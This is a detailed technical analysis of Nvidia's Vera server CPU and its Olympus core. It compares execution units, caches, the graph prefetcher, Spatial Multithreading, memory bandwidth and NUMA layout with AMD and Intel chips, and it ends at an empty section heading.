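Python programs should often benefit from both techniques, because the interpreter reaches almost every value through a pointer (a stored memory address) and repeatedly checks things that rarely change, such as an object's type. Nvidia recommends the two techniques for such software, but it attributes its 50% IPC gain over Grace to the whole design, so it is unclear how much each technique contributes.

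Value prediction is the rarest feature that Nvidia advertises. Academics have studied it for decades, but few companies have shipped it. According to Cozma and Lam, researchers have discovered it in Apple's cores, and AMD's Zen 1 and Zen 2 could predict the results of some floating-point instructions. They consider AMD's version quite limited and think that Olympus's is broader and closer to Apple's. If so, Nvidia would be early to bring general value prediction to servers, though not the first to sell it. Memory renaming is more common, and ServeTheHome notes that recent AMD cores use it too.

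### The execution units

The table compares how many operations of each kind the two cores' execution units can start in one cycle. The last column shows how many cycles pass in Olympus before another instruction can use the result, according to Nvidia's guide.

| Operation | Grace's core | Olympus | Cycles to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple integer (add, subtract) | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Integer multiplication | 2 | 2 | 2–3 |
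| Branch | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 128-bit vector, floating-point | 4 | 6 | 2 (add), 3 (multiply) |
| Load | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Store | 2 | 2 | 1, with the write to cache later |

Integer division is much slower because the hardware computes the answer in repeated steps. It takes 5 to 12 cycles for 32-bit numbers and 5 to 20 cycles for 64-bit numbers.

The Olympus core appears to have eight integer units, two of which can also do complex work such as multiplication. ServeTheHome gives this count, and the guide supports it, listing six units for single-cycle operations and two for both single-cycle and multi-cycle operations. The white paper's list of "eight simple" and "two complex" units, which Tom's Hardware repeats, suggests ten in total, but it evidently counts the two complex units twice.

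Sources also disagree about loads and stores. The guide and the text of the white paper both list four load units and two store units, but ServeTheHome reads the white paper's diagram as showing four units in all, two for loads only and two for either loads or stores. xpu.pub also noticed that Nvidia's documents conflict, and warned that the shared layout would reduce performance. Olympus could start six memory operations per cycle with separate units, but only four with shared ones. The guide's separate entries suggest six, but they may describe functions rather than physical units. A small test program that mixes loads and stores could settle the question.

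These differences also explain why the totals vary. ServeTheHome counts 18 units because it treats branches as part of the integer units and stores as part of the load units. The guide counts 26 because it lists branches and stores separately and adds two units that carry the data for integer stores.

A branch unit checks a prediction that the front end made earlier, and many of the branches it checks are not taken. The two extra branch units therefore don't mean that Olympus can follow four jumps per cycle. xpu.pub expects them to help when two threads share the core.

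A vector unit applies one instruction to several numbers at once. Each of the six in Olympus handles 128 bits, for example two 64-bit numbers or sixteen 8-bit ones, so together they process 768 bits per cycle. AMD's Zen 5 has four 512-bit units, but two of them can only add, so it can multiply 1,024 bits per cycle, a third more than Olympus. Zen 5 is better suited to software written for long vectors. Olympus's six units are more flexible when vectors are short or the program works on single fractional numbers, because even a single number occupies a whole unit, however wide the unit is.

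Nvidia's documents also differ on how many of the six vector units can run cryptographic instructions. The white paper lists two. According to the guide, all six can run the steps of AES, the most widely used cipher, but only one can run some other cryptographic instructions, including those for the older SHA hash functions.

This mix of units is close to that of the C1-Ultra, Arm's high-end core for phones and laptops. jia.je (2025), a set of notes on Arm's core designs, lists eight integer units in the same six-plus-two arrangement, six vector units, and three branch units, one fewer than in Olympus. The similarity suggests that the number of units is not what makes Olympus unusual. It does not show that Nvidia started from Arm's design, because two teams with the same instruction set and similar goals can easily arrive at the same numbers.

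Extra units help only if enough independent operations reach them. Apart from the branch units, no class of unit grew by more than half between Grace and Olympus, and few programs can use every unit in the same cycle. A 50% gain in IPC on ordinary software therefore has to come partly from better prediction and shorter waits for memory.

### The caches

Each Olympus core has three private caches, which differ in size and associativity, the number of places where a cache can store a given piece of memory. Higher associativity makes it less likely that two pieces of data the program needs at the same time will displace each other, but it gives the hardware more places to search.

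| Cache | Size | Places for each piece of data |
|---|---|---|
| L1 instruction | 64 KB | 4 |
| L1 data | 96 KB | 6 |
| L2 | 2 MB | 8 |

The L1 instruction cache holds 64 KB, or 16,384 instructions, which is twice the capacity of Zen 5's. A large instruction cache helps programs such as the machine-learning framework PyTorch, whose code is spread over many libraries. The L1 data cache is 96 KB, compared with 64 KB in Grace's core. The L2 cache is eight-way associative, according to TechSpot.

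An L1 load takes four cycles, and Cozma and Lam put an L2 access at roughly ten. At the 3.6 GHz clock that xpu.pub guesses, the two accesses would take about 1.1 and 2.8 nanoseconds. The 88 L2 caches together hold 176 MB, slightly more than the shared L3 cache.

Every memory access also needs an address translation, because programs use virtual addresses that the operating system maps to physical memory in blocks called pages. The core keeps recent translations in translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). The larger TLB in Olympus holds about 3,000 entries, which cover about 12 MB with 4 KB pages. A program that jumps around a larger area has to look up translations more often. Larger pages let the same number of entries cover more memory.

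Olympus can also run loads and stores out of order, within limits. When a load follows a store whose address is not yet known, both might use the same address. Olympus runs the load early if it predicts that they won't conflict. It holds unfinished accesses in buffers that Nvidia calls large without giving their size. According to xpu.pub, Arm's rules for memory order are looser than those of x86, which makes large buffers easier to exploit. These looser rules can also surprise programmers used to x86. If one thread writes a result and then sets a "ready" flag, another thread on an Arm chip may see the flag before the result, unless the program explicitly enforces the order.

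### The graph prefetcher

A prefetcher loads data into the cache before the program needs it. The simplest kind detects regular patterns. If a program reads the first, second and third elements of a list, the prefetcher fetches the fourth and fifth. Olympus has several prefetchers, and the one Nvidia promotes most handles indirect access, a pattern that looks random.

Programmers write it as A[B[i]]. B is a list of positions, and A is the list that holds the actual data. In a social network, B might contain the ID numbers of one person's friends, and A the profile of every member. If B starts with 7, 2 and 900, the program needs A[7], A[2] and A[900], which can be far apart in memory. Without help, the core does the following:

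1. It loads B[0] and waits for the value 7.
2. It multiplies 7 by the size of a profile and adds the starting address of A, which gives the address of A[7].
3. It loads A[7], which is probably not in the cache, and waits for main memory.
4. It repeats the process for B[1], B[2] and so on.

An ordinary prefetcher speeds up the loads from B, which are consecutive, but not the loads from A. Out-of-order execution helps somewhat, because A[2] does not depend on A[7] and the core can request both at once. But the core can look only as far ahead as the reorder buffer allows, and the work on each profile may fill that buffer quickly.

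Nvidia's graph prefetcher links the two lists. It observes that the values from B determine the addresses that the program then reads in A. (In its terms, B is the producer and A the consumer.) Once it has recognised the relationship, it works ahead of the program:

1. While the program is still busy with A[7], a prefetcher brings later elements of B into the cache.
2. The graph prefetcher reads one of those elements, for example 900, as it arrives.
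3. It calculates the address of A[900] from the relationship that it has learned.
4. It requests A[900] from memory, so that the profile is already in the cache when the program needs it.

Nvidia has not published how the hardware detects such pairs, how far ahead it works or how often it fetches data the program never uses. Useless fetches waste memory bandwidth and can push useful data out of the cache, although Vera has more bandwidth per core to spare than its rivals. Nvidia uses PageRank to demonstrate the prefetcher, Tom's Hardware reports. That algorithm ranks web pages by following the links between them, so it consists largely of indirect accesses.

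Nvidia also recommends the prefetcher for agents, which search indexes and follow dependencies between pieces of code, but that argument is weaker. The white paper describes a mechanism for array indirection, in which the positions are stored side by side in B and the hardware can read many of them early. Much of the data in ordinary software is instead stored in chains, where each item contains the address of the next. A prefetcher cannot jump ahead in a chain because it has to load each item to find the next. The benefit for an agent therefore depends on how its tools store their data.

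Cozma and Lam show that Intel has a similar prefetcher, although ServeTheHome wrote that, to its author's knowledge, neither AMD nor Intel did. Intel has shipped chips with a data-dependent prefetcher since at least 2022, and its Granite Rapids server processor has an "array of pointers" prefetcher. When a program steps through a list at regular intervals, the Intel hardware can treat each value it prefetches as an address and fetch the data there too.

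Nvidia and Intel both use the value from one load to prefetch the next, but the patterns differ slightly. Intel's server prefetcher handles lists that contain complete addresses. For A[B[i]], the hardware must also work out where A starts and how large its elements are. Cozma and Lam describe Intel's version as fairly constrained and say Nvidia's may handle more complex chains, so Nvidia may well have the more capable prefetcher, though it did not invent the idea.

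### Guesses that leak data

Value prediction and data-dependent prefetching both carry a security risk. When the core predicts a value wrongly, it discards the results, but the instructions that used the value may already have brought data into the cache. An attacker's program can time its own memory accesses to find out what is there. If those instructions used a secret to choose an address, the timings can reveal the secret. Data-dependent prefetchers can leak data even without a wrong guess, because a value in memory determines what they fetch. Researchers have used both kinds of hardware in Apple's chips to recover data that their programs had no permission to read.

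The risk matters more on a server than on a laptop because a server may run code from many customers at the same time. Agents add to the risk because their sandboxes run code that nobody has checked.

Nvidia's public statements on security describe Confidential Computing, which isolates virtual machines (software-defined computers that share one chip), encrypts the data of each with its own key, and encrypts data on the links to other chips. This stops an outsider, or the operator of the server, from reading a customer's memory directly. But leaks through speculation start inside the core, which has to decrypt data before it can compute with it. On value prediction, the white paper mentions only that the core verifies each guess afterwards. That check guarantees correct results but does not by itself remove the traces that a wrong guess leaves in the cache. Nvidia's descriptions of the value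 predictor and the graph prefetcher mention no defence against such leaks, and no way for software to switch either feature off while it handles secrets.

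## Is Spatial Multithreading different from ordinary multithreading?

Spatial Multithreading is a form of simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which runs two or more hardware threads on one core. The main difference is that two threads on an Intel or AMD core share the execution units freely, while Olympus normally gives each busy thread a fixed half. In tests that University of Bristol researchers published in November 2026, the second thread increased performance on scientific applications by an average of 11%. On smaller test programs, the effect ranged from a 39% loss to a 91% gain.

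### Why a core runs two threads

A single thread seldom keeps a wide core busy. Most of the execution units are idle while the thread waits for main memory or recovers from a wrong branch prediction. Neutral, a small program that simulates the paths of neutrons, is an extreme case. *NVIDIA Vera* (Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith, 2026) reports that Neutral ran at 1.17 instructions per cycle on an early Vera chip at the University of Bristol, on a core that can decode ten per cycle.

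A second thread can fill some of those gaps because its instructions do not depend on the first thread's. The core has to keep separate registers for the second thread and track its place in the program, but that takes far less silicon than another core. Grace has no SMT, and xpu.pub notes that Arm's own high-performance cores also lack it.

The threads compete for the same hardware, so each usually runs slower than it would alone. ServeTheHome's *Normalizing NVIDIA Vera Benchmarks to AMD EPYC Turin A Framework* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for recent x86 chips that a core running two threads does about 1.3 times as much work as it does with one. Each thread then runs at about 65% of the speed it would reach alone, so each program takes about 1.5 times as long. This tradeoff suits a server with a long queue of independent jobs better than an agent waiting for one compilation.

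With SMT, operators can often choose between total throughput and single-thread speed. xpu.pub (2025) describes this choice as SMT's unique advantage, and reports that cloud companies have begun to rent out whole x86 cores instead of always selling the two threads separately. The choice between speed per thread and number of threads that NVIDIA advertised for Vera in March is therefore a benefit of SMT in general.

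### How Intel and AMD cores share their hardware

The rules for sharing differ between pipeline stages. According to Cozma and Lam, the fetch, decode and allocation stages typically serve one thread per cycle. (Allocation reserves space for an operation in the core's buffers.) The core chooses a thread each cycle when both have work, but if one is stalled, the other can use the whole stage. *CSE560 Multithreading*, a set of lecture slides from Washington University in St. Louis, describes one rule for choosing, which is to fetch for the thread with the fewest unfinished instructions. This keeps a stalled thread from filling the core with instructions that cannot run.

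The execution and memory stages, by contrast, accept operations from both threads in the same cycle. If one thread has five additions ready and the other has one, six integer units can do all six at once.

The buffers need some protection, because a thread waiting hundreds of cycles for memory could otherwise fill the reorder buffer and block the other thread. Moore and colleagues explain that Intel's version of SMT, Hyper-Threading, splits the reorder buffer and the load and store buffers between the two threads. According to a reader's comment at Tom's Hardware, AMD's Zen 5 limits how much of some shared resources one thread can take, and relaxes many of those limits when a thread runs alone on the core.

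A fixed split guarantees each thread its share, but one thread can't use capacity that the other leaves idle. Flexible sharing uses the hardware more fully, but one thread can take so much that the other has too little. Intel and AMD combine the two approaches, as does Olympus, but Olympus divides much more of the core into fixed shares.

### What Olympus partitions

Nvidia's argument for partitioning concerns what the white paper, as reproduced by GamesBeat, calls the "noisy neighbor" effect, in which activity on one thread slows the other. If thousands of sandboxes share a group of servers, this makes the running time of each harder to predict. The white paper describes two ways to use a partitioned core:

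- One main thread runs at high speed while its twin handles background work such as timers, logging and network traffic.
- Two more isolated threads each run a job of their own.

The white paper did not explain how a core could do the first of these if its resources were permanently divided. In July, Tom's Hardware noted that it was unclear whether a busy thread could use its sibling's idle resources.

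Moore and colleagues have since answered much of that question after visiting Nvidia's headquarters. When Olympus detects that the second thread is idle, it gives the other thread the whole core. When both are active, it halves nearly all of its pipeline resources, and each thread uses only its own half. ServeTheHome had noticed that Olympus has an even number of every type of execution unit, which makes such a split possible. Two busy threads would each get four integer units and three vector units.

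The one exception is an optional setting in the BIOS, the firmware that configures a server when it starts. The setting makes the core divide the vector units only while both threads are running vector instructions. A thread doing heavy arithmetic can then use all six vector units while the other thread runs, for example, a Python script.

The table compares the two approaches when both threads are busy.

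| Part of the core | Intel and AMD | Olympus |
|---|---|---|
| Branch predictor | Shared | One of two ports for each thread |
| Fetch, decode, allocation | Usually one thread per cycle; Zen 5 has separate decoders for each thread | Half the width for each thread |
| Reorder, load and store buffers | Split on Intel; limits on some shared resources in Zen 5 | Half for each thread |
| Execution units | Both threads, in any proportion | Half for each thread; vector units optionally shared |
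| Caches | Shared | Shared |

It is unclear what Olympus counts as an idle thread. An operating system marks a thread as idle when it has no program to run on it. A thread that is waiting for memory still has a program, and the wait may last only a few hundred cycles. If Olympus treats that thread as active, its half of the execution units sits unused until the data arrives, even if the other thread could use them. An Intel or AMD core would let the other thread use them immediately. It is also unclear how long Olympus takes to switch between the divided and undivided states, which matters if a helper thread wakes up thousands of times a second.

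### The dispute over Nvidia's diagram

A diagram in the white paper compares "Traditional SMT (x86)" with Spatial Multithreading. In the x86 half, the two threads take turns using every stage from branch prediction to memory. The caption says that Vera avoids "opportunistic time-sharing". Cozma and Lam call this the first major technical error in the document. Threads normally take turns in the early stages of an x86 core, but the execution and memory stages can serve both in the same cycle, which is what "simultaneous" in SMT refers to.

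Their objection is correct, and the white paper's text partly supports it, since it describes traditional SMT as two threads that "opportunistically share" a core's resources. The diagram instead shows the threads alternating. Nvidia's March post was even less accurate, claiming that traditional SMT relies on "frequent context switching between threads". In a context switch, the operating system saves one thread's registers and loads another's. An SMT core holds both sets of registers all the time, so it can run both threads without a context switch.

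Some press coverage repeated the error. Tom's Hardware wrote in July that traditional SMT "time-slices execution", and a reader corrected it in the comments. In March, it had also written that Spatial Multithreading isolates the caches, but the Bristol paper states that the threads share them.

Cozma and Lam are also right that Spatial Multithreading is still SMT, because two threads run on one core in the same cycle. Partitioning is not new to x86 chips either, since Intel already splits buffers between threads. Zen 5 partitions its decoders more rigidly than Olympus does. According to the reader at Tom's Hardware, a Zen 5 thread can use only its own four decoders even when it is alone on the core, whereas a lone thread on Olympus gets all ten. But the name refers to a real difference in design, because Intel and AMD do not divide their execution units between threads.

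### How much the second thread adds

Moore and colleagues ran each program on Vera with one thread per core and then with two. The last column below is the gain divided by two, which is each thread's speed relative to having the core to itself.

| Program | Speed with two threads per core (one thread = 1) | Speed of each thread |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (neutron simulation) | 1.91 | 0.96 |
| EP (independent calculations) | 1.39 | 0.70 |
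| Scientific applications, average | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| FT (Fourier transforms, large input) | 0.61 | 0.31 |

Neutral spends most of its time waiting for memory and uses so little of the core that half the core is almost enough for each thread. In EP, each calculation depends on the one before, so a single thread cannot use the core's full width, but two threads provide two independent chains of calculations. EP was one of four of the nine NAS Parallel Benchmarks that gained from the second thread, by 13% to 39%. Among the full applications, the paper's figures imply gains of 14% for CASTEP, which calculates the properties of materials, 9% for the molecular simulator CP2K and 8% for the weather model WRF.

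These gains are small compared with those ServeTheHome measured on x86 chips, but the two sets of results come from different software. In ServeTheHome's tests, the second thread added about 12% on a Skylake-era Intel Xeon, 23–25% on Sapphire Rapids, 29–32% on Xeon 6 and 32–33% on AMD's Zen 5. The Bristol researchers also tested a Xeon 6, where the second thread added only 5%, even though they averaged only the applications that gained. The choice of programs therefore has a large effect, and the figures do not show that Zen 5 gains more from its second thread than Olympus does. The Bristol team could not settle that question because the Amazon server on which they tested Turin does not offer SMT.

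On the same kinds of application, Vera gained about twice as much from a second thread as Intel's chip did. This counts against the suspicion, which the reader at Tom's Hardware also voiced, that Nvidia was presenting a less sophisticated form of SMT as a strength. It doesn't prove that partitioning is the better method, because Vera has about twice the memory bandwidth of the Xeon in the test, and a second thread helps more when there is spare bandwidth. The researchers also ran most programs only once in each configuration, on an engineering sample that Nvidia supplied, so differences of a few per cent may be noise.

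The averages also allow a rough estimate for the helper arrangement that Nvidia recommends for agents. Suppose background work needs 5 milliseconds of a whole core's time in every 100. Without a second thread, the main program stops for those 5 milliseconds. With a second thread, if both run at 0.56 of full speed while they overlap, the background work takes 9 milliseconds and the main program loses the equivalent of about 4. The main program therefore gains only about 1 millisecond in 100, plus the time the operating system would have spent switching between the two. The larger benefit is that background work can start immediately. A helper with few instructions to run would leave most of an x86 core's execution units to the main program, but on Olympus it takes half of them while it is active, apart from the vector units if the operator has changed the BIOS setting.

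### Do the threads still slow each other down?

Nvidia makes its strongest claim in its June 2026 datasheet, where it says that partitioning is "eliminating the thread-contention slowdowns under load". The result for FT contradicts this, as the program ran at 0.61 times its normal speed with two threads per core.

The caches were responsible, because each thread works on its own data and two sets of data did not fit where one had. Moore and colleagues counted 3.4 times as many requests that missed the L2 cache and went to the shared L3, and 5.5 times as many that also missed the L3 and went to main memory. On a smaller input, the second thread made almost no difference. When the researchers made the program process its data in smaller blocks, two threads per core gave a 13% improvement on the large input. Software can therefore avoid some of this contention, but only if someone tunes it for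 the chip. Tom's Hardware reports that Vera can also reserve parts of the L3 for particular customers, which would protect them from other customers on other cores, but the two threads on one core would still compete for its L1 and L2.

A more modest claim, that partitioning makes performance more predictable, is plausible, because a thread with its own execution units cannot lose them to the other thread. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia, at Hot Chips in August, presented Spatial Multithreading as performing as well as traditional SMT with less noise between threads, but the article gives no figures for either. The Bristol results cannot confirm the reduction in noise, because both threads on each core belonged to the same program, whereas agents would put unrelated programs on the same core. A direct test would time one sandbox repeatedly while changing what runs on the other thread, then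 do the same on a Turin server with SMT enabled and compare how much the times vary.

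## How are the 88 cores connected to each other and to memory?

All 88 cores and the L3 cache sit on one piece of silicon, and an on-chip network carries data between them. Requests that miss the L3 go to one of several memory chiplets next to that silicon. Vera has about twice the peak memory bandwidth of the AMD chip Nvidia compares it with, and its delays between distant cores are shorter and more consistent. Nvidia's comparisons make both advantages look larger than they would be for many buyers.

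### The six dies

According to ServeTheHome's report from Hot Chips, Nvidia divided Vera into six dies because the chip needed more than the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure (the reticle). The dies sit on a single interposer, a base layer that carries the wiring between them.

According to the same report, Nvidia kept the cores together and moved only the memory and input/output (I/O) circuits to other dies. AMD, by contrast, splits up its cores. The count of six also matches an uncovered chip that ServeTheHome examined in March, which had one compute die, four memory dies and one I/O die, plus two spacers that are only filler. BEP Research, a newsletter, quotes Nvidia giving the same explanation.

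Vera is Nvidia's first CPU to be divided this way. Memory controllers and I/O circuits gain little from the newest manufacturing processes, so a chip designer can save the most expensive silicon for the cores and cache.

Unlike Vera, AMD's Turin also splits its cores across several dies. According to AMD (2025), a central I/O die holds the memory controllers, and each core die has its own connection to it. The EPYC 9755 has 16 core dies, each with a cluster of eight cores and 32 MB of L3 cache. A read from main memory therefore crosses from one die to another on both companies' chips, but on Vera, data can pass between any two cores, or between any core and any part of the L3, without leaving the die.

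### The route from a core to memory

Nvidia calls the on-chip network the Scalable Coherency Fabric. Coherency means that no core uses an outdated copy of a value, so when one core changes a value, the fabric invalidates the copies in other cores' caches. The fabric is a mesh, a grid of switches with cores and pieces of the L3 cache attached. It spreads the coherency work across the grid instead of sending every request through one central unit.

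A request for data takes this route:

1. The core checks its own L1 and L2 caches.
2. If neither has the data, the request enters the mesh through a coherency switch node, which passes it towards the piece of L3 responsible for that address.
3. If the L3 has the data, the mesh carries it back. If another core has a newer copy in its private cache, the core receives that copy instead.
4. If the data is nowhere on the die, the request continues through a memory switch node to a memory die, whose controller reads one of the eight memory modules.
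5. The data returns through the mesh to the core.

Nvidia has named the switches but has not published every rule, so step 2 follows the usual practice for caches of this type in assigning addresses to pieces of L3.

NVIDIA specified in March that the fabric's 3.4 TB/s figure is its bisection bandwidth, the rate at which data can cross an imaginary line that cuts the network in half. If memory traffic spreads evenly over the chip, about half of it crosses that line. With the memory running at its full 1.2 TB/s, that is 0.6 TB/s, less than a fifth of the bisection bandwidth. The rest is available for traffic between cores and the L3, so the mesh is unlikely to limit memory access.

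Vera's cores share 164 MB of L3 cache, or 1.9 MB per core. AMD's EPYC 9755 has 512 MB, or 4 MB per core, but it is split into 16 separate 32 MB pieces. A Tom's Hardware reader explained that an AMD core die does not store its data in another die's L3. A program running on one core can therefore fill at most 32 MB of L3 on the AMD chip, but potentially all 164 MB on Vera. When every core is busy with its own data, each AMD core has about twice as much L3.

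Sharing the L3 also increases the number of programs that can compete for space in it. A sandbox on the AMD chip competes with the other programs in its cluster of eight cores, while on Vera it may compete with programs on all 88. Vera can limit this competition by reserving parts of the L3 through MPAM, a standard Arm feature that can also divide up memory bandwidth and monitor what each program uses. The operator has to set those limits, whereas AMD's separate caches provide some isolation automatically.

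### Memory bandwidth per core

Peak memory bandwidth is the width of the connection multiplied by the number of transfers per second. Vera has eight memory modules, each 128 bits wide, so one transfer moves 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes. At 9,600 million transfers per second, its peak bandwidth is 1,229 GB/s. The EPYC 9755 has 12 channels of DDR5, the usual server memory. Each channel is 64 bits wide and makes 6,400 million transfers per second.

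| | Vera | EPYC 9755 |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per transfer | 128 | 96 |
| Transfers per second | 9.6 billion | 6.4 billion |
| Peak bandwidth | 1,229 GB/s | 614 GB/s |
| Cores | 88 | 128 |
| Peak per core | 14.0 GB/s | 4.8 GB/s |
| Nvidia's measurement per core | 12.7 GB/s | 3.1 GB/s |
| Share of peak reached | 91% | 65% |

The measured ratio of 4.1 is the product of three factors. Vera's memory has 2.0 times the peak bandwidth, fewer cores share it (a factor of 1.45), and Vera reached a larger share of its peak (a factor of 1.41).

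ServeTheHome objects to the second factor, arguing that the 96-core EPYC 9655 would have been a more relevant rival because its core count is closer to Vera's. That chip has a peak bandwidth of 6.4 GB/s per core, which reduces Vera's theoretical advantage from 2.9 times to 2.2. If it reached the same total bandwidth as the 9755 in Nvidia's test, the measured ratio would fall from 4.1 to about 3.1, so most of Vera's advantage would remain.

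ServeTheHome also points out that the comparison is partly between newer and older memory, since Turin dates from 2024. AMD's 2026 generation, Venice, has 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than Vera.

The third factor is harder to judge. Vera's 91% is credible because Phoronix, a site that tests hardware under Linux, also measured about 90% of the peak, as Nvidia reported in May. The AMD chip's 65% may depend on how Nvidia configured the test server. The published set-up for that server lists the processors, memory and compiler, but not the firmware setting that controls how the chip spreads data over its memory channels.

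Nvidia's claims about total bandwidth are also inconsistent. Multiplying the measured bandwidth per core by the number of cores gives 1,118 GB/s for Vera and 397 GB/s for the AMD chip, a ratio of 2.8. But Nvidia claims more than three times the total bandwidth in its white paper, perhaps based on a separate test. In June, it had claimed only twice the total bandwidth and three times the bandwidth per core, ratios close to those of the theoretical peaks.

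A core can use its share of bandwidth only if it has many requests open at once. If each access takes 200 nanoseconds and returns 64 bytes, a core needs about 40 requests in progress to receive 12.7 GB/s. The large load buffers and prefetchers in Olympus are therefore as necessary for this result as the memory itself. With the same latency, a program that waits for each value before requesting the next would receive only 0.3 GB/s on either chip.

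### Latency under load

Memory latency is the time between a request and the arrival of the data. It rises as the memory gets busier, because requests have to queue. Nvidia's test increases the traffic step by step and measures the latency at each level. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia wrote the test program itself but has published it on GitHub, so others can repeat the measurement.

Nvidia reports up to 40% lower peak latency for Vera. In its chart, the AMD chip's latency rises steeply before the chip reaches maximum bandwidth. Nvidia attributes the rise to traffic between dies and between groups of cores that are closest to different parts of memory.

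Vera's higher peak bandwidth is part of the explanation. Programs that together read 400 GB/s use a third of Vera's peak bandwidth but two thirds of the AMD chip's, so the queues on the AMD chip are longer even if the two networks are equally good. The connection from each AMD core die to the I/O die may also become a bottleneck. AMD sells some models with two such connections per core die, which suggests that one is too slow for some customers.

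The 40% figure applies to heavily loaded memory, so it does not show that a single read is faster on a mostly idle Vera. A lone agent with a small working set would benefit little. The result matters more for a server running many sandboxes or a large database.

### Latency between cores

Programs that use several cores often pass data between them, for instance when one thread releases a lock that another is waiting for. On Vera, these transfers stay within the mesh. On the AMD chip, a transfer between clusters goes from one core die through the I/O die to a second core die, and the coherency responses take a similar route back.

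Nvidia measured the delay between each pair of cores and found up to 50% lower latency on Vera. But Tom's Hardware reports that the EPYC 9755 was slightly faster than Vera within one AMD cluster, while Vera was much faster across the whole chip. The white paper also claims up to 60% lower L3 latency. This too probably refers to reaching data in another AMD cluster's L3, since AMD's cores can reach their own cluster's L3 quickly. HotHardware also reports a claim of up to three times the core-to-core bandwidth of chiplet designs.

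ServeTheHome accepts the measurements but questions their relevance to agents. Agent sandboxes generally use one to four cores, which fit inside a single eight-core AMD cluster. Mainstream operating systems and container software normally keep a sandbox's threads within one cluster, so the sandbox seldom uses the slow paths shown on Nvidia's chart. Vera has a real advantage if the software scatters the threads across the chip.

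ServeTheHome also argues that the comparison reverses for programs that need more than 88 cores. A program with 128 threads, each on its own core, fits on one EPYC 9755. On Vera, it needs 40 cores of a second processor, and the link between processors is slower than the link between dies. A program that needs more than 176 Vera cores has to cross a network to another server.

Given these objections, Vera's single die helps only programs that frequently share data among more than eight and at most 88 cores. Large databases and graph programs can do this. Most individual agents do not, and in the Brown University experiments a single agent gained almost nothing from more than four cores. Nvidia's case for Vera as an agent processor therefore depends much more on core speed and memory bandwidth than on core-to-core latency.

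Nvidia gave up some core density for this uniformity. Ian Buck, an Nvidia executive, told Tom's Hardware that the choice "will come at the cost of the legacy workload", meaning conventional cloud services, for which many small cores work well. Nvidia also concedes, in a post on unpredictable delays in live services, that no CPU can remove them all. Operating-system scheduling, network interrupts and the software's memory clean-up still cause delays on a chip with a single compute die.

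### Where the 32 NUMA domains come from

In a system with non-uniform memory access (NUMA), some memory is closer to a core than the rest. The hardware reports each group of cores and its nearest memory to the operating system as a NUMA domain, so that the operating system can keep a program close to its data. Each Vera chip is one domain, so a server with two chips has two. According to the white paper, x86 servers can have as many as 32.

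That number applies only if the operator chooses it. SUSE, which sells a version of Linux, states in its tuning guide that two-processor EPYC servers have had two NUMA domains since AMD's second generation, including Turin. A two-processor Vera server also has two.

Firmware settings can change it. Broadcom's *Guidance for AMD EPYC BIOS and NUMA Configuration on VMware ESXi* describes one setting that divides each processor into one, two or four domains, and another that treats each core cluster as a domain. There is also a mode that combines both processors into one domain, which Chips and Cheese's *Evaluating Uniform Memory Access Mode on AMD’s Turin ft. Verda (formerly DataCrunch.io)* tested. For a server with two EPYC 9755s, the choices are:

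| Setting | NUMA domains |
|---|---|
| Both processors combined | 1 |
| One per processor | 2 |
| Two per processor | 4 |
| Four per processor | 8 |
| One per core cluster | 32 |

Nvidia's figure matches the last row, with 16 clusters on each of two processors. Cozma and Lam criticise the white paper for presenting a configurable layout as an "unavoidable 32-node maze". The white paper says "as many as", so its claim is literally true, but a reader could easily conclude that AMD's customers have to deal with 32 domains.

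Some customers choose the finer division. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology enables the cluster option on its computing servers that use the generation before Turin, according to its *AMD 9004 CPU*. It does this so that the operating system can identify which cores share an L3 cache and keep related threads together. These domains do not have separate memory, since the clusters on a processor reach memory through the same I/O die.

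The setting also does not change the hardware. An EPYC with one domain still has 16 separate L3 caches, and Broadcom warns that reaching another cluster's cache can take significantly longer. Nvidia is right that software has more to account for with AMD's layout, though the number of domains is a poor measure of how much more. Vera's access times vary too, because requests to the far side of a mesh pass through more switches, but the differences are usually small enough for programmers to ignore.

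The white paper similarly argues that chiplet processors spread their device connections over several chiplets, so administrators must decide carefully where to plug in a network card. AMD, however, describes Turin as having these connections on one central I/O die. The argument fits Intel's Xeon better, which has multiple I/O dies according to ServeTheHome.

### Phone memory on removable modules

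Vera uses LPDDR5X, a low-power type of memory developed for phones and laptops. The memory sits on eight small removable modules called SOCAMM2, whereas manufacturers normally solder LPDDR5X next to the processor, as Nvidia did with Grace. Each module holds 32 to 192 GB, for a total of 256 GB to 1.5 TB.

Much of a memory system's power goes into sending signals along wires. Each time a signal changes, the circuit has to charge or discharge the wire. The energy this takes is roughly proportional to the wire's capacitance (its ability to store charge) and to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage alone would cut the energy to about a quarter. Ordinary server memory sits on long upright modules, some of them far from the processor. SOCAMM2 modules lie close to the chip, so the wires are shorter and have less capacitance. LPDDR memory also uses a lower signal voltage.

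Sources give three different figures for the memory's power:

- **Under 30 W.** NVIDIA used this figure in May for the single-processor system that Phoronix tested.
- **30 to 40 W.** The white paper gives this range for a full set of modules, depending on capacity.
- **About 50 W.** Cozma and Lam attribute this figure to Nvidia in their critique of the white paper.

The first two are compatible if the Phoronix machine had smaller modules or did not use them at full intensity. The third conflicts with the white paper's text as GamesBeat reproduces it, so 30 to 40 W is the better figure. The disagreement has little effect on the total, which would be between 480 and 500 W for a processor set to 450 W and its memory.

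Nvidia says ordinary DDR5 draws more than 100 W per processor, and a faster variant called MRDIMM draws more than 200 W when fully installed. If the first figure is right, Vera saves at least 60 W per processor, or about 15 kW in a rack of 256. The saving per bit would be larger still. At full bandwidth and 40 W, Vera's memory would use about 4 trillionths of a joule per bit, compared with 20 for a DDR5 system that uses 100 W at 614 GB/s. But Nvidia does not state how much data the memory was moving when it drew 30 to 40 W. In its March post and June datasheet, Nvidia claimed only that Vera needs half the memory power of DDR5 systems, or somewhat less. That is a safer assumption until someone measures both systems under the same load.

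Removable modules solve the main practical problem of LPDDR in servers. With soldered memory, one faulty chip can force the owner to replace the whole board, and the buyer has to choose the capacity at purchase. Vera also corrects memory errors and can stop using a failing page or channel while the server keeps running. Cozma and Lam note that the modules in conventional servers offer more capacity and are easier to replace, but use more power and board space. Vera's eight modules would not suit a database that needs several terabytes of memory next to one processor.

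### Links to GPUs, other CPUs and devices

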